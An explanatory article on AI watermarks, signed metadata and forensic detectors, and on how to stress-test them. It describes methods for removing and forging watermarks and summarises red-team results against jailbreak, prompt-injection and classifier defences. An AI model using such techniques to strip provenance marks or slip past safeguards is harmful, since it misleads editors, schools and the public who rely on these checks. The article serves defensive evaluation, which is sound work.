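# Stress-testing AI detection and provenance tools before relying on them

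## What are detection and provenance tools, and what does it mean to stress-test one?

A provenance tool records or reveals where a piece of content came from and how it changed. Interest in these tools has grown with generative AI because people often cannot tell whether text, pictures and voices come from a person or from software.

The tools come in three families. Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin that travels with the file and is protected by a digital signature. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that an AI system's output carries from the moment it is made, and that a matching detector can read. A forensic detector is a classifier (a program trained to sort items into classes) that uses the content alone, with no planted signal, to judge whether an AI system made it. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) studied 49 legislative and policy documents from the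 United States and the European Union, and point out in *AI Watermarking* that public debate tends to call all three "AI watermarking". This does some harm, because the families differ in who can run the check and in how informative a negative result is.

### What each family adds or reads

Most signed metadata follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a C2PA-compliant program makes or edits a picture, it writes a note into the file giving the tool, the time and the kind of change, and signs the note cryptographically. Anyone with a C2PA reader can then check who signed it and whether anybody has tampered with it since. The standard is not specific to AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, reports that Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers also use it. A signed note can therefore also authenticate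 a real photograph, so a checker has to read the note as well as find it. OpenAI's checking service counts a picture as OpenAI's only if the signature is valid, the signer is OpenAI and the note records AI generation, according to the service's documentation, *Content provenance*.

You can conclude almost nothing from a missing note, because a screenshot has no note and many programs and platforms drop it when they convert or upload a file. An intact note shows who signed the record, but it doesn't prove that the picture is truthful.

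A watermark is part of the content itself, so it survives copying and pasting. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method for text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and often several candidates would do equally well, such as "grey" or "overcast" for the sky. Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. Someone who holds the key can later check whether a passage agrees with it more often than expected by chance. Image watermarks alter the pixels or the random noise from which the image generator starts.

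Whoever holds the key decides who may check a file for the mark. One reason to limit access is that a person with unlimited use of a detector could keep altering a file until the detector no longer found the mark. OpenAI limits the rate of queries to its checker and forbids people from using it this way.

A watermark detector can return a negative result on AI-written text for several reasons. The text may come from another company's model, or from an older model that didn't add a watermark. It may be too short, or so factual that the model had little choice of words. Someone may also have rewritten it. A positive result shows that the model chose the words, but not whose ideas they express. If Claude translates a person's essay, the translation carries Claude's watermark throughout, but if Claude only lightly proofreads the essay, it may carry too little of the watermark to detect.

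Forensic detectors, such as the well-known commercial tool Pangram, need no key and no cooperation from the company that built the model, so they can be tried on the output of systems that embed no signal. They look for habits of style, such as words and sentence patterns that a model uses often. Because their evidence is only that a text resembles model output, they can mistake the work of a person who writes that way for a model's. A classifier also returns a verdict on every text, so when it doesn't find a model's patterns, it answers "human". That answer means only that the text lacks the patterns the classifier learned in training.

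### Who uses what in late 2026

Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. The large companies have been adding marking where it was missing, some faster than others.

Google's SynthID is a set of watermarks for several kinds of media. Search Engine Journal reports that it marks text from the Gemini app and website, and lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as Google's watermarking partners. Google has also open-sourced the text version.

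OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to images in 2024. It adopted the SynthID watermark for images in May 2026, as *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes, and for audio at the end of July. It reasoned that metadata holds more detail but a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. In October it introduced its own text watermark, textGrain, for ChatGPT users in the EU and made it optional for developers everywhere. Anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's public checker, but only research, academic and similar institutions can use its text detector, and they have to apply.

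Meta announced Content Seal, an invisible watermark for pictures from its Muse Image model, in July 2026. Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video* describes the public checker that came with it as a preview, with a cap on the number of checks. (Meta Seal, a similarly named suite of open-source research tools, is a separate thing.)

Anthropic announced its text watermark, a version of SynthID's text method, on 14 August 2026 and applies it worldwide. By early December, the model table in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* showed text watermarks on every model listed, back to Claude Opus 3, with a warning that six of the older models do not carry the mark reliably in every configuration. In August, the company said a detection service would follow "soon". So far, the service is only in private preview for eligible organisations, including regulators,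 fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools, and for some business customers who must check their own output. The general public can use Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but that tool reads only the signed metadata in files. For now, the public has no official way to check whether Claude or ChatGPT wrote a particular paragraph.

### Error rates and the threshold

A watermark detector or a forensic detector gives an item a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of AI-made items that the tool flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other items that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

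For image watermarks, the chance of a false alarm is easy to calculate. *WaveMark* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides a 64-bit message in each picture, and its detector later reads 64 bits back. The detector also reads 64 bits from a picture without the mark, but only about 32 of them match the message, by chance. The threshold is 46 matches, which chance alone would reach about three times in 10,000. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) uses a 256-bit message and requires three quarters of the bits to match, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion tries. Both calculations assume that the bits from an unmarked picture behave like fair, independent coin tosses, and this should be checked on a large set of unmarked pictures before relying on the results.

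Text offers less room for a watermark. OpenAI designed textGrain's detector to wrongly flag about one unmarked passage in 100. In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules*, Desmarais reports that at this setting, in a test on psychology questions, the detector caught about 80% of marked passages 200 tokens long (about 150 English words) and 95% of those 400 tokens long. Detection also varied by language in OpenAI's own trial across the EU's 24 official languages, from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish at the same false-positive rate.

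A false-positive rate of 1% is easy to misread. The chance that a flagged item is really AI-made also depends on how common such items are among those checked, which can't be determined from the detector's properties. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 passages, 50 of which carry the mark, with a detector that catches 80% of marked passages and has a 1% false-positive rate. It will correctly flag 40 passages and wrongly flag 9 or 10, so nearly one flag in five is a mistake. If only 5 of the 1,000 carry the mark, wrong flags outnumber correct ones by more than two to one.

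### A worked example: the green list

The easiest text watermark to work through by hand dates from 2023, which makes it history as a product, though researchers still use it as a reference. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, divide the model's vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, using a secret key. Before the model picks each word, the scheme adds a small bonus to the score of every green word, so green words turn up more often than they otherwise would. The detector does not need the model at all. It rebuilds the lists from the key, counts the green words and computes

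z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of words in the text, g the number of green ones, and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An author who knows nothing of the lists should hit about γT green words by accident. The denominator is the standard deviation of that accidental count, so z expresses the surplus of green words in standard deviations.

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked 200-word text should contain around 100 green words, give or take about 7. A text with 130 has a z-score of 30/7.07, or about 4.2, so a detector with a threshold of 4 flags it. Under the normal approximation, an unmarked text has roughly a one in 30,000 chance of reaching that threshold.

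If someone then replaces half the words at random, about 65 of the 100 remaining original words are green, as are about 50 of the 100 replacements, since each replacement is equally likely to fall on either list. The expected green count is 115, and z drops to about 2.1, well under the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch about half of such edited texts but would also wrongly flag about 2% of all human-written texts.

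This calculation holds for a single fixed list. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes that the lists in the original scheme change with the preceding words, unlike those in a later variant. If each list depends on one preceding word, replacing a word spoils the evidence at its own position and the next. The same edit then leaves the signal intact at only a quarter of the positions, the expected count falls to 107 or 108, and z falls to about 1.1. The signal is even more fragile when each list depends on more preceding words.

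A bigger bonus would help, but it would make the text worse. With a very large bonus, the model picks only green words, whether or not they fit, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains. The formula is also flawed because it treats the count of green words as if it followed a normal curve. In tests on 200-token texts, *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found more false positives than the theory predicted. The one in 30,000 above is best read as the formula's prediction until false positives are counted on real human writing.

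Deployed schemes score text differently. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes SynthID's text method as a kind of knockout tournament among candidate words, with the key and the preceding words determining the winners. OpenAI's textGrain prepares several adjusted versions of the model's word probabilities that average out to the original, and the key selects one of them at each step. Neither scheme has a green list to count, so the formula does not apply to them. Detection still relies on a comparison with chance, and every replaced word still removes some evidence.

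### Removal, forgery and the stress test

Replacing words until z falls below the threshold is a removal attack, the general name for a change to marked or AI-made content that makes the detector miss it. A forgery attack makes content carry a false mark of origin. A forger might want a genuine photograph to test as AI-made, or a libellous text to look like the output of a particular company's model. Removal lowers the true-positive rate. A stricter threshold may not stop forgery, because a good forgery scores as high as content that really has that origin. One attack can also be much harder than the other on the same tool. Signed metadata is often lost by accident, for example, but forging it requires a signature that other people's software will accept.

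Ordinary edits can remove a watermark by accident, so they need to be tested separately from deliberate attacks. Robustness is how well a tool keeps its accuracy when content changes, and Fábrega and colleagues list "honest" and "adversarial" robustness as separate properties. People crop pictures, compress them and adjust the contrast without thinking about watermarks, while an attacker chooses changes for their effect on the detector. Good results on ordinary edits are a poor guide to results under attack. In tests by Cao and colleagues, an existing image watermark, T2SMark, kept more than 99% of its bits through noise, blur, cropping, contrast changes and compression, but only about 52% under one purpose-built attack, which is close to chance.

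A stress test is a deliberate attempt to make a tool fail under stated conditions, to measure its limits. In the worked example, an editor who knew nothing about a fixed green list had to replace 100 words to bring the count of green words from 130 down to 115. An editor who had the list could do it by swapping 15 green words for red ones. A forger with the list could use 29 swaps to raise an ordinary human text from 100 green words to the 129 needed for a flag. The watermark and threshold were the same in each case, but how strong the watermark appeared depended on what the attacker knew and wanted. Testers therefore write down a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend, and a result applies only to that attacker.

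Failing to find a weakness, or even the watermark itself, needs the same care. Without a key or detector, Desyatirikov tried to determine whether Claude Fable 5.1 carried the watermark that Anthropic says it does. A published test found no sign of it in any of the ten initial set-ups. Experiments on a smaller open model then showed one way this can happen. SynthID's text method leaves a passage unmarked when the words leading up to it have already occurred. If the software also counts words in the user's prompt, a test that plants its chosen words there measures the part of the output left unmarked, while the rest carries the watermark as usual. Nobody outside the company knows whether Claude's version works like this.

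## Why should researchers attack a safety tool before anyone relies on it?

Researchers who publish attacks on watermarks and detectors tend to defend the practice by arguing that people with a reason to beat a tool will study it and change their tactics until something works. In their view, the tool's designers are badly placed to prepare for this because they overlook flaws in their own work. If the public trusts the tool anyway, it may end up worse off than with no tool, so outsiders should attack the tool first, while few decisions depend on it.

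Strong evidence shows that designers overlook flaws, though most of it comes from related fields. Whether a flawed tool is worse than none depends on what people would do without it.

### People adapt to detectors

Some students already use "humanizers", AI programs that rewrite a text so that forensic detectors are less likely to flag it. Digital Trends' *Claude is getting ambitious with watermarking, and I can smell the problems* reports that some students run their own unaided writing through these programs because they fear being falsely accused. Detector companies are developing ways to recognise text that has been rewritten this way.

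These students don't need to know how a detector works. Once someone had found out what makes a detector fail and built a program to exploit it, anyone could use the program. People without expertise may later be able to beat a tool that only experts can beat today.

Designers of other safeguards expect the same behaviour. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and they expect adversaries to keep developing new attacks on defences that used to work. A test that only replays old attacks is therefore a poor guide to how a tool will perform once people want to beat it. An adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows how the particular defence works, is a better guide.

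### Kerckhoffs's principle

Testers have to decide how much this attacker knows. Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people build and use a system, and sooner or later one of them will talk or lose a copy. Replacing the whole design after such a leak is slow and expensive, while replacing a key is easy.

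The principle also makes test results easier to interpret. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the defence's strength rather than the attacker's limitations.

Signed metadata fits Kerckhoffs's principle well because the C2PA standard is public and only the signing keys are secret. A watermark can fit it too. A tester following the principle would know everything about the green-list scheme except which words are green. A watermark that survives only because nobody has heard of the lists fails the test. Forensic detectors are a harder case because they have no key. Their only secrets are the trained classifier and its settings, so a strict tester has to assume that the attacker has a copy.

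Claude's text watermark relies partly on a secret key, which is the kind of secret Kerckhoffs allowed, and partly on Anthropic's decision to open its scanner only to selected organisations. In FIU News' *Will Claude's new AI "watermark" keep us all honest?*, Mustafa Ocal, who researches AI detection at Florida International University, says that all the AI professors he knows, working together, could not find the mark. He also expects that removing it from a long text would take heavy editing, because nobody outside Anthropic knows which words carry the signal.

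Limiting access to the scanner makes it harder to remove the watermark by trial and error. But each organisation that Anthropic admits is another place where access could leak, so a claim that the watermark is robust should not depend on keeping the scanner private. Limiting access also keeps out most of the people who might find and report a flaw.

### How designers' own tests have held up

The longest record of designers misjudging their defences comes from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, such as a handwritten 7 with added noise that makes the classifier read it as a 0. The early episodes are old but still relevant, because a forensic detector is also a classifier that people try to fool.

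Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the classifier. Such an attacker usually changes an image in small steps, following the classifier's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, in some cases by accident. The usual attack then failed, and the designers took this for robustness, although images that fooled the classifier still existed.

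Athalye and colleagues found those images by other methods. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while staying within the threat model stated in each paper. Under attack, the accuracy of the six fell to between 0% and 9%. The researchers covered every paper at the conference that made this kind of claim, except those whose defences came with a mathematical proof, so seven in nine is a fair estimate of how common the flaw was there.

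One of the two remaining defences, adversarial training, trains a classifier on attacked examples until it classifies them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy, and the new attacks did not contradict its designers' claims. They had also run the checks that reveal a useless gradient, so careful self-testing is possible. But it is difficult, because trying ten attacks shows only that those ten don't work. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a designer has to show that no attack can succeed, because one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails.

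Hardly any designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017. By 2020 nearly all of them did, but they still overestimated how well their defences worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences from the field's main conferences and cut the accuracy of every one substantially below what its designers had claimed. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to all the designers before submitting their paper. All but one team replied, and every team that did agreed that the attacks worked.

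Expert reviewers miss flaws as well. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence that a top security conference accepted even though one of its results was mathematically impossible. The defence was tested on images of handwritten digits, with pixels ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey. A classifier can then only guess among ten digits, so its accuracy against the strongest attack cannot exceed about 10%. The paper proposing the defence reported more than 60%. Carlini broke the defence by changing one line of its test code, and then broke two successive repairs just as easily. Carlini reports having broken more than 30 published defences.

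The pattern continued with language models. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences in October 2025. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as an email. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and none proved robust.

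The results for two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, depended heavily on the choice of test. The attack success rate was as low as 1% with a fixed set of known attacks, but above 95% for both defences with an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

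These re-evaluations have limits. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it was to beat, so an ordinary attacker might do much worse. The same few specialists also appear repeatedly, and Carlini took part in every re-evaluation. None of the defences was a watermark, but watermark designers can just as easily make the usual mistake of testing with attacks that don't take the design into account. The image watermark T2SMark also held up better against ordinary edits than against a purpose-built attack.

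### When a developer invites the attack

Some developers now ask outsiders to attack their tools. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two trials of classifiers that screen what people ask a model and what it answers. In the first trial, Anthropic offered independent testers up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and none of them found one.

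That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and let anyone attack it, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the trial and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

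Participants in the public trial spent only slightly more effort than those in the private one and found what the private group had not. However, Anthropic had changed the system in between, so the comparison does not prove that a larger crowd finds more. The public trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have responded to the attacks it saw.

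The software developer Simon Willison criticised the choice of target, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Whoever sets the rules of a trial decides what counts as a failure, so a test by outsiders can still depend heavily on the judgement of the tool's developer.

The choice of testers also matters. After the trial, further testing exposed two broad weaknesses, and Anthropic redesigned the classifiers. Participants in its bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for one interim version. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

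Anthropic reports that testers of the final version found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts and more than 1,700 hours. Testers of the older design had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. If attempts were independent and equally skilled, 198,000 attempts at the older rate would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new design is probably stronger, but the count is too small to be sure.

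Outside testers also need to be free to report bad news. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators must have independence as well as expertise, and that they should not own shares in the company they assess. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models pursuing unintended goals was low, but questioned the company's methods. Anthropic had the right to veto the review.

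### When a trusted tool is worse than none

A flaw in a provenance tool does more damage if the tool has led people to stop being careful. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns of false confidence in content marked as genuine. Unmarked content can gain credibility too, because people find items without a warning more believable when other items carry one. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect.

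Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed the effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). They attached warnings to some false news headlines. People who saw these warnings rated the headlines without them as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing warning no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check.

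The experiment used fact-checkers' warnings, so it does not measure how people react to AI labels. An AI label means something different, because an AI-made picture can illustrate a true story and a real photograph can mislead. But a reader who knows that a platform labels AI pictures could easily reason in the same way and assume that an unlabelled picture is real. That inference is sensible only if the detector catches nearly everything.

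In a made-up example, a picture editor receives 1,000 pictures, 500 of them AI-made fakes. Checking a picture by hand costs £1 and always gives the right answer, while publishing a fake costs £4. Without a detector, the editor checks every picture and spends £1,000.

Now the editor gets a detector that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real pictures. The editor rejects everything it flags. Of the 595 pictures left, 100 are fakes, or about 17%, so publishing one unchecked costs 67p on average. That is less than the £1 for a check, so the editor stops checking. Publishing the 100 fakes costs £400, which is a large saving even after counting some loss for the five real pictures wrongly rejected.

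But suppose people have learned to beat the detector, and it now catches only 10% of the fakes while the editor still believes it catches 80%. The editor publishes 450 fakes at a cost of £1,800, nearly twice the cost of having no detector. An editor who knew the true figure would have rejected the 55 flagged pictures and checked the other 945 for £945, which is slightly cheaper than having no detector. In this example, an editor who trusts the detector and stops checking loses more money than one without a detector whenever it catches fewer than half of the fakes.

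The editor needed to know the true detection rate, but not how people were beating the detector. The need to test a tool before relying on it therefore does not by itself justify publishing every attack in full.

The result also depends on the editor having checked pictures by hand before. If the editor would otherwise have published all 1,000 unchecked, the fakes would have cost £2,000, and even the detector that catches 10% of them would have saved £200. A weak tool does harm when it replaces another precaution, or when it makes people more likely to believe the fakes it misses.

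This helps to answer an objection from Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In an article carried by The Indian Express, Barrington said that watermarking may not be watertight, but that catching even 90% of cases would be a great leap from zero. Barrington is right if the alternative is that nobody checks anything. Many people who post AI pictures make no effort to hide the pictures' origin, and a tool can be useful against them even if it doesn't stop experts.

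When a tool replaces checking, the harm depends on whose fakes it misses. If the editor's detector catches 90% of the fakes from careless people and none from people who set out to beat it, trusting it is better than having no detector until about 44% of the fakes come from the second group. But a deliberate deception is likely to do more damage than a careless post. If publishing a deliberate fake costs £40 instead of £4, the limit falls to about 4%. A stress test can show how easily people could beat a detector, though it can't predict how many will try.

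The detection rate may also be much lower than 90% even when nobody is trying to deceive. The same article reports that Meta's detector recognised all 40 pictures Reuters made with Meta's Muse Image, but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size. Meta's website said the detector could identify its pictures even after cropping. Meta responded that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could lose the signal. Reuters found this in the week of the tool's release, before many people could have come to rely on it.

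Researchers are getting fewer chances to attack these tools before anyone relies on them. The EU now requires AI-generated content to be marked, so newsrooms, schools and platforms can start building rules around the marks while researchers are still testing them. Those rules are harder to change once people have organised their work around them.

A detector that people wrongly trust can also hurt honest people. The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for writers, ran ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022 through five detectors, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. Pangram and Grammarly classified all ten as human, while Sidekicker flagged all ten as mostly AI-generated. The Guild warns that authors can lose their contracts and reputations because of false results like these.

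Ten articles are enough to show that a publisher should not judge this kind of writing with Sidekicker, but too few to show that a detector is safe. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of such articles would still flag none of the ten about 6% of the time. The test also did not measure how much AI-written text the detectors that passed would miss.

### Could constant reports of failure put people off?

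If every new tool makes the news by failing, people may decide that none of them is worth using. The Digital Trends column, for example, cites the poor record of AI detectors as a reason to worry about Claude's watermark, even though it accepts that a planted signal works differently and should be more reliable. The failures of forensic detectors had hurt the reputation of a tool that doesn't share their main weakness. One column can't show how common this reaction is, but the concern that people will dismiss all such tools is reasonable.

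Keeping quiet about failures would not make the tools stronger, and people who want to beat them would keep looking for weaknesses. Reports of failure also need not be as discouraging as they sound. Carlini points out that most security defences are eventually broken, and criticises only those that fail basic checks. Tests also identify tools that hold up, as adversarial training did in 2018 and as Pangram and Grammarly did on the Guild's articles.

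A test is more useful when testers report how the tool failed and how often. A headline saying that someone has "broken" a watermark gives readers little reason to trust any watermark. Reuters described the edit it tested and counted the misses, so someone using Meta's detector could learn that a negative result means little if the picture may have been cropped.

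## How is a stress test run so that its result means something?

The detection rate in a stress test depends on both the tool and the tester's choices. The tester decides what the attacker can do, how many false alarms the detector may raise, which changes to make to the content, and how much damage they may do. Changing one of these choices can lower the same watermark's detection rate from 95% to 45%.

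Two public benchmarks show how researchers make these choices. *WAVES* (2024) covers three image watermarks and 26 attacks. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents WaterPark, a platform that by May 2025 covered ten text watermarks and twelve removal attacks. Many of the models and watermarks tested are now old, so the scores are mostly out of date, but the test designs are still useful. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer, Google DeepMind, tests the watermark in Google's AI-generated images.

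### State what the attacker can do

A stress test starts with a threat model. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), lists questions that the threat model should cover. Can the attacker generate more watermarked content, or get unwatermarked content from the same model? Can the attacker query the detector, and how often? Does the detector return only yes or no, or a score that shows whether an edit helped?

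The green-list watermark is a convenient way to compare four levels of access:

- With no access to the system, an attacker has only the marked text and changes words blindly.
- With queries only, an attacker can submit each new version to the detector and see whether the mark is gone.
- An attacker who knows the method but not the key can't tell which words are green, but can run the same scheme with a different key and practise on that.
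- With full access, an attacker has the list itself. That is why 15 chosen swaps did the work of 100 random replacements in the earlier example.

These levels can't be simply ranked, because an attacker who can make queries but doesn't know the method may do better or worse than one who knows the method but can't query anything. The usual names for the levels also vary in meaning. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses "no-box" for an attacker who knows nothing about the system. *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2024) uses it for an attacker who can't use the company's model but may know exactly how its watermark works.

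An image watermark called Tree-Ring shows why results at different levels can't be compared. Tree-Ring hides its mark in the random noise that the image generator starts from. To find the mark, the detector first passes the picture through an encoder, a program that turns it into a compact set of numbers. One attack in *WAVES* exploits this step by making small pixel changes that greatly alter those numbers. When the attacker had the encoder that the generator used, the detector found the mark in 45% of the pictures on average. When the attacker had only one of four other encoders, the detector found it in between 89% and 95%. *WAVES* recommends avoiding publicly available encoders. For a company that uses one, the 45% is the relevant figure.

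### Fix the false-positive rate

Lowering a detector's threshold until it flags nearly everything can make it look robust. Testers therefore choose an acceptable false-positive rate, set the threshold to match, and keep it there during the attacks. *WAVES* allows 0.1% and Liang and colleagues allow 1%.

Some papers instead report a single score that summarises performance over all thresholds. Gowal and colleagues found this score too insensitive, because most of those thresholds produce far more false alarms than anyone would accept. They also use the same threshold for every kind of edit. People using a detector can't know whether someone has cropped or compressed a picture, so a tester who resets the threshold for each edit will overstate the detector's robustness.

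Gowal and colleagues count false alarms on real pictures, because research has shown that the bits a detector reads from unmarked pictures don't behave like fair coin tosses. Counting needs a large sample. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 unmarked pictures. A tester who sees exactly ten can conclude only that the true rate probably lies between 0.05% and 0.18%.

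### Try ordinary edits, then adaptive attacks

To represent ordinary use, Gowal and colleagues chose 30 edits that are easy to make on a phone or in a social media app without changing the picture's meaning. They tested each edit at a random strength and at its most severe setting. The detector for SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, identified 99.98% of marked pictures at random strengths and 99.72% at the most severe settings, with a 0.1% false-positive rate. For WAM, the best of the other watermarks, the detection rates were 90.6% and 83.4%.

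A watermark's average score across edits depends on the mix of edits in the test. StegaStamp, an older watermark, scored 100% when the edits added noise but only about 25% when they changed the picture's geometry. A test with many noise edits and few geometric ones would give it a high average despite that weakness.

Edits can also do more harm together than separately. Liang and colleagues tested one text watermark against two simple kinds of edit, one that disturbed how the text divides into tokens and one that disturbed the order of the tokens. The watermark resisted each edit alone, but applying both cut its detection rate by 83 percentage points compared with a single edit.

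For their adaptive attack, Diaa and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the published method but has no key, no detector and no marked text from the company. Such an attacker can still practise on marks made with other keys, which is how the researchers adapted a small, freely available language model to rewrite text.

In a test on one watermark, with the detector set to a 1% false-positive rate, simple word-level edits evaded detection less than 20% of the time. Rewriting by language models that the researchers had not adapted succeeded 62% to 86% of the time. The adapted models evaded all four of the study's main watermarks more than 96% of the time. A designer who tried only the word-level edits would have reported that the watermark usually survives.

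A model adapted to one watermark also evaded the others at least 94% of the time, so an attacker gained little from knowing which watermark was in use. Diaa and colleagues suggest this is because all four watermarks work on individual tokens. With Tree-Ring, by contrast, having the right encoder made a great difference. It is hard to predict how much inside knowledge will help an attacker, so testers have to measure it.

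The researchers propose training new watermarks against adaptive attacks. They also suggest looking for watermarks that depend more on meaning than on individual words, according to MBZUAI's *Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models* (2025), an article from the university where two of them work. The study did not test whether such defences would withstand attacks.

### Check that the result is still useful

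Anyone can remove a watermark by destroying the picture, so *WAVES* plots the detection rate against the damage each attack does. It combines eight automatic measures of damage into a single score, and 90% of the attacked pictures score below 0.9.

Two attacks on a watermark called Stable Signature show why a stress test should measure damage to the picture as well as detection. Both attacks cut detection to almost zero. Blurring spoiled the picture badly, with an average damage score of 1.20, while having another AI model redraw the picture scored only 0.30. Redrawing works because the last stage of the image generator adds Stable Signature's mark, and redrawing replaces that stage. An attacker doesn't need to know anything about the watermark to do this. *WAVES* suggests training watermarks on redrawn pictures as a possible defence.

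Automatic measures can miss flaws that people notice at once. Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 human ratings for each watermark, half on marked pictures and half on unmarked ones. They mixed in some obviously flawed pictures and excluded raters who overlooked too many of them. Two watermarks that scored well on the automatic measures got poor ratings from people, particularly when the flaws were small. The study covered only damage from watermarks, but there is no reason to expect automatic measures to judge damage from attacks any better.

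Diaa and colleagues report a 96% evasion rate, but they relied mainly on language models to judge the rewritten text, and they acknowledge that people might disagree. If human readers found a fifth of the successful rewrites useless, the attack's real success rate would be about 77%, which would still be a serious failure for the watermark.

The threat model should also state how good the attacker's output has to be, which depends on what the attacker wants. A student needs an essay that a teacher will accept, while someone passing off a fake as a leaked photograph may not mind if it looks rough.

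### Report what the attack costs

Diaa and colleagues needed less than seven hours on one graphics processor, at a cost of under $10. Most of that went into preparing the model, which only has to be done once. Rewriting another text then only requires running the model, so someone with thousands of texts would pay very little for each.

Liang and colleagues exclude from their threat model expensive attacks and attackers who have a stronger language model than the one that wrote the text. They reason that such attackers could use the stronger model to write the text instead. They tried ChatGPT anyway, and a single rewrite cut the detection rate of every watermark they tested to below 30%.

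Leaving out such attackers makes sense when comparing watermark designs, but less so when a school is deciding whether to rely on one, because a student can easily paste a marked essay into another chatbot. The result might also be different today, because ChatGPT now marks text for users in the EU, and having it rewrite an essay there could replace another company's watermark with OpenAI's. The first company's detector would still miss the essay, but OpenAI's might flag it.

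### Test removal and forgery separately

A watermark that survives editing makes one kind of forgery easy. If a model writes a harmless paragraph about a politician and someone changes three words to make it libellous, the detector still links the paragraph to the model. Zhao and colleagues point out that a single detector can't both tolerate edits and accept only what the model wrote word for word. They propose two separate checks: a tolerant one for finding AI-made content and a strict one for deciding whether a company's model is the source of it.

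An attack that removes a mark may fail to add one. In one attack in *WAVES*, the attacker trains a substitute detector on marked and unmarked pictures, then looks for changes that fool it. The attack cut detection of Tree-Ring marks to about 50% on average, but it failed to put the mark on clean pictures. The changes disrupted the encoder's numbers enough to destroy a mark but were too imprecise to create one.

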